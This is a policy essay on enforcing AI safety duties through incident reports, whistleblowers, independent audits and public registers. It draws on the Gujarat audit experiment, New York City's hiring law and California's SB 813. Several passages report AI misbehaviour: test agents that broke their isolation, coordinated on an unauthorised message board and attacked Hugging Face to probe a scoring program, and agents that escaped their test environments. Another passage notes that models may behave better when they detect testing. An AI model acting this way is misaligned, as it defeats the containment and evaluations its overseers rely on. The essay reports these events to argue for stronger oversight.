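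SB 53 lets the public report only critical safety incidents, and the form asks why the incident qualifies as critical. An injured app user could hardly answer that. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A complaints line for AI would need a much simpler form and staff whose job was to compare answers across complaints.

Employees can provide stronger evidence, because one engineer may have seen the whole pattern. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who reveal a violation of the act or a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, so a billing engineer who noticed the $3 overcharge would have to rely on that law.

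The possibility of whistleblowing also makes developers more willing to report, even if they don't know who might talk. Suppose an employee has a 20% chance of exposing a concealed diffuse breach and triggering a fine. The overall chance of a sanction then rises from 6% to about 25%. With a $1 million penalty for concealment, the developer would report a breach that carried a fine of up to about $330,000, compared with about $64,000 without the whistleblower.

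### Floods, leaks and costs

Lower reporting thresholds could leave officials with so many trivial reports that they miss the important ones. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots mishandled about 4 million American conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025. If each became a report that took five minutes to read, it would take about 170 people working full-time for a year to read them all.

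Officials don't need to read every incident report. For common failures, a developer could report how many conversations of a certain kind its chatbot had and how many went badly, and send a random sample for checking. A sample of 1,000 would give the failure rate to within about three percentage points. Rare and dangerous events, such as an agent escaping from a test, would still need individual reports within days. Regular totals would also show how exposure was changing, which incident databases mostly can't. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers already run several layers of automated monitoring, so developers should already have much of the data.

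Security is a better reason for caution. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody else's agent do the same, and a government database full of such accounts would be worth stealing. California's legislature gave this as its reason for exempting reports from the public records law. But the risk usually shrinks once developers have fixed the weakness. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a regulator could adopt a similar delay. SB 53 sets no date for making individual reports public. Customers won't be able to tell from the anonymised yearly summary which developer to avoid, so it will add little to the business that a careless developer stands to lose.

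This secrecy is also much harder to justify for diffuse harms, because they seldom involve a weakness that anyone could exploit. An attacker could learn something from the logs of the Hugging Face break-in, but not from a notice that a credit model had refused too many people in certain postcodes. Regulators could therefore publish most reports of diffuse harms straight away.

New York will charge large developers for the office that handles their reports. If it cost $10 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, a trivial amount for companies of this size. The same duties could be a serious burden for a small firm that sells scheduling software. The effect on users' privacy is harder to dismiss than the expense to large developers. To find diffuse harms, a developer has to keep records of what people asked and what the model did, and Sidhu and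 colleagues warn that this raises privacy concerns. Somebody who asks a chatbot about suicide may reasonably not want the conversation stored for years or included in a sample for officials. Developers could delete names and keep only the parts they need, but a long enough conversation can identify a person without a name.

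## Can independent audits check duties that outsiders cannot observe?

An independent auditor can look for breaches that a developer has not noticed or would rather not report. If a developer skipped the security test on a model that runs a town's waterworks, an auditor who asked for the test results would discover the omission before it harmed the water supply.

Audits are therefore well suited to checking duties to take precautions, which sympathy and lawsuits do little to enforce. But "audit" covers several different activities, most of which would not measure a diffuse harm.

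### Four kinds of check

Suppose an auditor examines the credit model that penalises certain postcodes.

| Kind of check | What the auditor does | What this could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | Reads the developer's policies and test reports | There is no report of a test for bias by postcode | A report describes a test that nobody ran |
| Testing the model | Submits invented applications that differ only in postcode | The model gives some postcodes lower scores | Loan officers ignore the scores, or follow them blindly |
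| Inspecting internal practice | Interviews staff and reads their messages and logs | An engineer noticed the pattern and her manager told her to drop it | Nobody inside has noticed the pattern |
| Measuring effects on the population | Compares the lender's decisions on thousands of real applicants | The lender refuses more reliable families in those postcodes | Something other than the model explains the difference |

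Auditors can detect the harm itself only by measuring effects. With the other checks, they can find reasons to expect harm, which may be enough to prove that a developer breached a duty to test or report.

Measuring an effect may take little data or more than exists. If the lender refuses 30% of reliable applicants from the penalised postcodes and 20% of those from elsewhere, an auditor needs about 300 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The effect of the diagnostic program in the earlier example is much harder to detect, because the program causes only one extra missed diagnosis per 10,000 patients. If doctors miss a diagnosis in 1% of patients anyway, the auditor would need about 16 million patients assessed with the program and 16 million without it, but the program has assessed only 5 million.

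Testing works better for harms this diffuse. The auditor could run the program and a corrected version on the same 100,000 old records, where the fault should cause about ten extra errors. But no one can build the corrected version until someone suspects the fault.

### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor has five clients, and each pays it $2 million a year. If the auditor reports a serious breach at one of them, that client will probably hire somebody more lenient next year, and the auditor will lose $2 million. If it hides the breach and the truth comes out, it will lose its reputation and the whole $10 million. Reporting the breach is then the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure is above 20%. Audits are needed for breaches that outsiders can't observe, and for those the chance may be close to zero.

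If a public body chose the auditor and paid it a fixed fee, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of exposure would make lying not worth the risk.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state's pollution control board. Auditors need technical qualifications, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

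Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try a different system for two years. They studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
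- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance without being too conspicuous.

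The results for all pollutants were less extreme but still poor. The last row of this table is a rough calculation that assumes auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

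The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

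Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the board's penalties. When a plant polluted at more than ten times the limit, the board warned it of closure or disconnected its utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when a plant was over the limit but below 1.5 times it. Honest audits therefore made plants cleaner mainly where a heavy penalty was likely.

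The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the gains might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

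These figures show how much an auditor's honesty could matter for a hidden AI breach. In the earlier example of a diffuse breach, the developer could save $5 million by skipping a precaution, and only a sanction above $83 million would deter it. Suppose an auditor now reports breaches to a regulator. The auditor knows which developer it is auditing, so every reported breach can be traced, and a traced breach still leads to a successful action 40% of the time. If AI auditors were as unreliable as those under Gujarat's old system and reported 35% of breaches, the sanction would have to exceed about $36 million. If they reported 86%, a sanction of about $14.5 million would be enough.

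### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest could easily arise in audits of AI developers. Duflo and colleagues believed that it existed in every market for third-party audits, and in every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired the auditor directly.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI audits. Two chemists who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, which they can compare with a numerical legal limit. AI auditors could repeat each other's work in the same way if they ran a fixed set of test questions. But two inspectors who interviewed a developer's staff might honestly disagree about whether the company took its safety rules seriously, and it would be unfair to cut one inspector's pay for that.

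Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Probably far fewer organisations could evaluate a frontier model, and each would need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do with a client's books.

Gujarat's board also had much stronger sanctions than most AI regulators. In the year before the study, it cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. An honest audit that leads only to a $1 million fine under SB 53 may not change a developer's behavior much.

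Some weaknesses of the Gujarat system would also carry over. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution-control equipment just for the visit. A developer could similarly improve its practices temporarily for an inspection, and a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested. About 30% of plants submitted no audit under either system, usually because they claimed the rules did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that did not submit audits.

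### New York's hiring law

New York City gave employers a similar way out. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly audit for racial and sex bias. The employer picks and pays the auditor, and must post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

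It is hard to tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a program's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and work history 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to a third each, it no longer needs one, even though the program will reject nearly the same people. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and nobody outside can see how they weigh the score.

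The 18 reports are therefore consistent with almost any level of compliance. If 5% of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 20 should have posted an audit, and 92% of them did. If half of the employers used one, about 196 should have posted an audit, and only 9% did. A missing audit does not prove a breach, because the investigator can't tell whether the employer had to post one. The study calls this "null compliance".

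The law also gives employers a reason to withhold a bad result. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. US anti-discrimination officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but an employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 may be sued for discrimination under other laws. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not posting results at $547,500 a year and notes that a lawsuit could cost far more.

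Nearly all the reports the students found gave ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or the employers with worse results may have posted nothing. A larger collection would not show which explanation is right if those employers still posted nothing. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who tried to gather every audit published by early November 2024, found 44 reports.

Officials were not much better at finding breaches. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know that a program assessed them, let alone how much weight it had. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 review of the department's work. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The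 department had found one problem in 32 published audits. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

These possible breaches appeared in public documents. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better reviews will still miss employers that wrongly decide they are exempt. The city could make every large employer declare whether it uses a hiring program and, if it claims an exemption, explain why. A false declaration would then be a breach that an inspector could prove.

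Laws on frontier developers are harder to evade in this way because they apply above a set amount of computing. A company might still understate how much computing it used, but it could not avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives the model's answers.

### Auditors who don't ask permission

Some auditors can work without a developer's invitation because they test products that anyone can buy. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified people as male or female from photographs. The audit used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The programs misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

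Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.5% to 4.1% for Megvii, from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

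This suggests that an outside audit can get a hidden fault fixed without legal pressure, but the evidence is limited. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The companies it did test also knew roughly what kind of photographs the next test would contain, and may have improved more on those than on the faces their customers were scanning.

The Gender Shades researchers had no client to lose, so they avoided the conflict of interest. But they could test only what the product did. An auditor needs access to a developer's internal operations to discover that it skipped a security test or ignored an engineer's warning.

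### Who would audit the AI developers?

California's SB 53 and similar laws in Illinois and New York require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, but an outsider can't easily check whether a developer follows its framework. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about the people who might check.

SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for approving these auditors. The criteria must cover auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors that misrepresent their findings or lose their independence.

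CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of that year's laws. An earlier version included a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency estimated that running the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

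The table compares SB 813 with New York City's law and the Gujarat experiment.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | California's SB 813 | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a firm need an audit? | Yes, if it uses a covered tool | No | Yes, if it is a covered plant |
| Who picks the auditor? | The employer | The developer | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The employer | The developer, at market rates | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
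| What access does the auditor get? | The law leaves this open | Whatever the developer agrees to | Visits in three seasons to take measurements |
| Who sees the results? | The public sees a summary | The law requires a yearly report on the auditor's methods, but not on its findings | The plant and the regulator |
| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing under this law | Nothing automatic, though an audit can be evidence in a lawsuit | The regulator can fine the plant or close it |

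SB 813 bans any payment that depends on the result of an audit. This is sensible, but an auditor paid a flat fee still has the more important incentive, which is to be hired again next year. Gujarat's old system had several similar safeguards, and its auditors still concealed about two-thirds of the excessive readings. The agency could go further when it writes its criteria, for example by limiting how many years an auditor can serve the same developer. Having the state assign the auditors would be better still.

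The more basic weakness is that no developer has to hire an auditor. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still hire an auditor because the act makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. But developers have the least reason to volunteer when an audit would expose serious problems.

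Newsom seemed to accept this within days. On 18 September he asked for proposals to place approved auditors permanently inside frontier companies and have them verify the companies' safety frameworks, according to Random Lengths News. The November recommendations would require independent testing, the paper also reports.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that day, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An external auditor who reports to board members can at least bypass managers who don't want to hear bad news. But because the accord is voluntary, a company can hire a lenient auditor without breaking any law, and no official can penalise it for ignoring a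 harsh one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a potentially stronger check, which is to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this for AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match the commitment. CalMatters describes this as a change in the industry, because several of the largest developers fiercely opposed a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits.

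An evaluator embedded in a company could see much more than one who visits for a week. She would know which tests staff had postponed and would be harder to mislead with tidy paperwork. Companies' promises to embed evaluators improve access, but do not by themselves determine who picks the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish. Unless a company gives up control over these decisions, it can end the arrangement when the findings become embarrassing.

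Embedding could also make evaluators less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers every day might find it harder to write a report that delays their launch, even if somebody else pays her salary.

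### What outside access revealed about the Hugging Face attack

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown what an outsider can learn from a developer's records. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems in July 2026, but it could not see what OpenAI's agents had been writing to each other. METR described this in a report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

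About 1,200 agents were being tested on their hacking skills, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The message board shows that a precaution, keeping the agents apart, had failed on a large scale. An inspector could have looked for that failure before anything left OpenAI's systems, whereas an outsider who knew only about the break-in might conclude that one agent had found a security gap. The agents' motive also affects the remedy, because better protecting the answers would not by itself have removed their reason to attack.

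But METR investigated only after a known victim had come forward. If the agents had filled the message board and attacked nobody, OpenAI would have faced no public pressure to let anyone read it. California later learned by subpoena about dozens of escapes that OpenAI had not made public. An evaluator already inside the company might have found and reported them sooner, provided she had the right to see the logs and to tell somebody.

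The attack also left a clear trail in OpenAI's own records. An evaluator would need both the developer's logs and the hospitals' records of later patient outcomes to find the harm done by the diagnostic program.

### Secrets, skills and standards

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or expose weaknesses to hackers. The risk is real, but a company can reduce it by having evaluators work on its premises and computers. SB 813 lets auditors black out sensitive passages in the documents they submit to the state, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This seems a fair compromise, because a court that doubted the explanation could still ask to see the original.

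A shortage of skilled auditors is harder to fix. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and an evaluator who hopes to join those companies has another reason to be lenient. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a few dozen evaluators could cover them. The shortage is worse for ordinary products such as hiring tools, which thousands of employers may use. Most employers rent these tools from a vendor, so one thorough audit of the vendor could replace many shallow ones. New York City couldn't require vendor audits because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere. *Null Compliance* also notes that neither the employers nor their auditors typically have the vendor's training data.

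Auditing standards are also immature. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules let the auditor decide how to access a program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an audit omit some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the report discloses the omission. Suppose a tool had a selection ratio of 0.7 from January to June and 0.9 from July to December. An audit of only the second half of the year would report 0.9, and few applicants would read the note saying that the first half was left out.

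The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. This is a good reason not to trust every auditor on the register, but a weaker reason to wait, because auditors will probably develop better methods by doing audits and comparing their results. SB 813 at least requires the state to convene working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Clear standards would not be enough on their own, though, since auditors in Gujarat had a precise limit for every pollutant and still reported false readings below it.

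### When a bad audit is worse than none

Gujarat's unreliable environmental audits did limited damage because nobody believed them. The state's pollution control board treated its reviews of them as a formality. If people believed an unreliable AI audit, it could make a careless developer less likely to be punished than it was before the audit.

An auditor might miss the breach in the diffuse breach example and give the developer a favourable report. A court might later accept the report as evidence that the developer had been careful. If this cut the chance of a successful action from 40% to 20%, the overall chance of a sanction would fall from 6% to 3%, and the sanction needed to deter the breach would double to about $167 million. Customers and journalists might also stop asking questions, which would make the breach less likely to be discovered.

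Diffuse harms make it easy to mistake a passed audit for evidence that a system is safe. New York City's audits of hiring tools cover race and sex, so a tool could pass every year while rejecting older applicants or people with gaps in their employment. Even with an honest auditor, a frontier model could pass a thorough test of whether it helps users make biological weapons and still give slightly worse medical advice to one group of users. A useful audit report would therefore state which harms the auditors looked for, whether they measured any effects on real people, and what the company would not let them see.

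## Do public registers and published records change what firms do?

Publishing an audit report or other safety record lets customers, workers, investors and voters respond to it, as well as the regulator. This can raise *R*, the term in the earlier formula for the trade and reputation that a developer expects to lose through a breach, even if no court or official acts.

Publishing a record changes what a firm does only if the record is accurate enough to show the problem, somebody reads it, and that reader has some way to penalize the firm. The firm must also find it cheaper to improve its conduct than to make the record look better.

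Suppose a law makes lenders publish their refusal rates by postcode, and one lender's credit model wrongly refuses families in a few districts. Correcting the model would cost $5 million. There is an 80% chance that the figures show the pattern and, if they do, a 50% chance that somebody notices and the lender loses $20 million in business. The expected loss from leaving the model uncorrected is $8 million, so the lender corrects it. If the chance that somebody notices were only 5%, the expected loss would be $800,000 and the lender would do nothing. With the chance at 50%, if the lender could hide the pattern for $1 million by merging the postcodes into larger areas, it would do that instead of correcting the model, unless the expected penalty for hiding it was above $4 million.

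Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe a similar cycle. A law makes firms disclose new information, the people who use it change what they do, and the firms notice and respond. They argue that this works only when both users and firms make the information part of their routines. Users need to care about it, understand it and have it at hand when they make a choice. Firms sometimes respond before the information is published. For example, American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out.

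Disclosure often fails to change what firms do. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. One failure described in the 2004 paper closely resembles unseen AI harm. Several American states required hospitals to disclose medical errors, which by one estimate killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year. Few people are present when an error happens, and the patient, the nurses and even the doctor may not recognise it. Most patients also ignored the hospitals' report cards and went where their own doctors advised.

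### Mines, workplaces and tap water

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring SEC-registered companies to include their mines' safety citations in their financial reports. The government had been publishing the citations on its website since 2000, so the law made no new information public. But few people visited the website, which ranked 54,506th in the United States in 2015.

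*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This drop in productivity suggests that the mines really were operating more carefully.

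Public anger over the disaster might have affected SEC-registered companies more than others, which would make the law's effect look larger than it was. But the two groups of mines had followed similar trends over the previous ten years and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered both. Christensen and colleagues think investors may explain part of the improvement. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by 0.41% on average.

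Workers can also pressure firms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of American workplaces each year. In 2009 OSHA's regional offices began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Where the cutoff is $40,000, an employer that owes $41,000 has probably behaved much like one that owes $39,000, but only the first appears in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity.

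After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017), put the figure at 40 or more, so the number is uncertain, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, adds that employers improved only where unions were strong, even though people elsewhere could read the same press releases.

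Contaminated tap water is closer to an unseen harm, because people may drink it for years without noticing. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to write a yearly report listing contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to customers, while smaller ones only have to display a copy and provide it on request. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead found that Massachusetts suppliers that had to mail the report cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. The data, described in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, cover 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003.

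These suppliers had been breaking the rules about once every two years, and the improvement reduced that to roughly once every three years. Customers could hardly switch to another supplier, and the state already knew about the violations. Bennear and Olmstead therefore think the suppliers feared a political response, an explanation they did not test directly.

### When firms report on themselves

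Mine and workplace records are based on government inspectors' findings, but the Toxics Release Inventory relies on American factories to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with readings from government air monitors. Factories reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls. The factories were not necessarily lying, since many of them estimate their emissions rather than measure them, and monitors also pick up pollution from other sources.

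Fung and colleagues still judge that the inventory led manufacturers to reduce their total releases. But some factories reduced releases only on paper, by changing their definitions or estimation methods. Others may have switched to unlisted and possibly more toxic chemicals. Newspapers made this worse by ranking the "worst polluters" by weight. A factory that stopped releasing 100,000 pounds of a mild irritant would look very good in such a ranking, even if it kept releasing 500 pounds of a carcinogen.

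A firm can also game a measure without reporting anything false. Under the main American rule on bacteria in water at the time of the Massachusetts study, a large supplier was in breach if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with three positive samples out of 40 had a rate of 7.5%, but it could avoid a violation by taking another 20 samples, which would lower the rate to 5% if they were all clean. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found signs of this practice in Massachusetts. Some of the improvement after suppliers began mailing their reports may therefore have come from extra sampling rather than cleaner water.

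AI developers could easily do the same. Suppose a company must publish the share of conversations about self-harm that its chatbot handles badly, and the figure is 10% (1,000 out of 10,000). If the company widens its definition of such conversations to include 10,000 mild remarks about feeling low, all of which the chatbot handles well, the figure drops to 5% even though users are no safer.

### The restaurant grades

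For years the best-known success in this field was Los Angeles County's restaurant grading system, which began in January 1998 and gave restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Fung and colleagues rated the system "highly effective" based on this research, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades.

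Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% fall and then showed that the grades probably did not cause it. Jin and Leslie had used five years of hospital data, while Ho and colleagues used 26. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same estimated effect.

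In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not significant, and suggest the grades might have improved restaurants outside the county too. The response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, says adding only two earlier years of data removes the effect. Ho and colleagues seem to have the better argument, because cleaner restaurants in 1998 can't explain a decline that began in 1994.

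Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers may well have preferred restaurants with an A. But the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, rather than that inspectors were grading more generously. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A published score can therefore improve, and customers can respond to it, without much change in the harm it is supposed to measure.

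### What the better records have in common

Mortgage lending is the closest precedent for the credit-model example. Since 1989, American banks have had to publish their lending decisions by neighbourhood and by applicants' race, sex and income. Campaigners used the figures to negotiate with individual banks, and regulators considered them when a bank wanted to merge. Fung and colleagues rate this system highly effective too, although lending to minorities grew in the 1990s partly for other reasons.

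The data could show that rejection rates differed by race and ethnicity, but not why. In Boston, banks rejected about 28% of black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had to collect 38 more facts about each applicant, including credit history, to find that about eight percentage points of the gap remained between otherwise similar people.

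| Record | Who produces the figures | What readers can compare | Who can make the firm pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Government inspectors | Violations of the same safety rules | Investors |
| OSHA press releases | Government inspectors | Penalties above a fixed amount | Workers with strong unions |
| Mailed water reports | Suppliers, using required tests | Contaminants against legal limits | Voters, probably |
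| Mortgage data | Banks, in a standard format | Approval rates for different groups | Campaigners and bank regulators |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Factories, often by estimate | Pounds of listed chemicals | Neighbours, customers and the press |

The more convincing successes come from registers and records that report the same specific measure for every firm and are read by someone with some power, often granted by law. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of case studies, concludes that disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour and that the most promising ones work through legal mechanisms.

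AI safety mostly lacks a common measure. Every mine faces the same rules, whereas each frontier developer largely sets its own tests and the standard for passing them. Common measures are possible for some harms. The Gender Shades audits compared companies' programs on the same photographs, and a regulator could similarly require every lender to report refusals by postcode in one format. A common measure of damage to public debate is much harder to imagine.

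Published records of AI harms do not always reach someone with power over the developer. A hospital that learns its diagnostic program misses illnesses can buy another one, but families refused credit because of a model are not the developer's customers. A published record would help these families mainly by giving a regulator or campaigner the evidence to act.

### Public registers of AI systems

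Existing registers of AI systems mainly describe what the systems are for. They contain few measurements of what happens to the people affected.

The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, such as credit models. A provider must enter the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and its instructions for use, which must include its expected accuracy. The provider does not have to enter how many people the system has refused or how often it has been wrong in practice. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, but private banks and employers need not, so a family could find the credit model in the database and still not know whether its own bank used it. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

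The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, so providers effectively do not have to register these systems until December 2027. The database has no record of compliance to judge yet. As passed in 2024, the Act also requires providers to register systems they consider exempt if those systems are in a high-risk area. New York City's hiring law has no such requirement.

Britain's register, which uses the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Registration has been compulsory for central government departments since February 2024, but only as a matter of policy, with no fine for failing to register. In November 2024, the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the requirement began. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according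 to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and it has grown since. A 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies had found that 37% were already using AI.

The British records are fairly detailed, and each explains how a tool works, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. But in December 2024, the *Guardian* revealed that a program for detecting benefit fraud selected people of some ages and nationalities more often than others. The evidence came from the government's own analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request rather than from the register.

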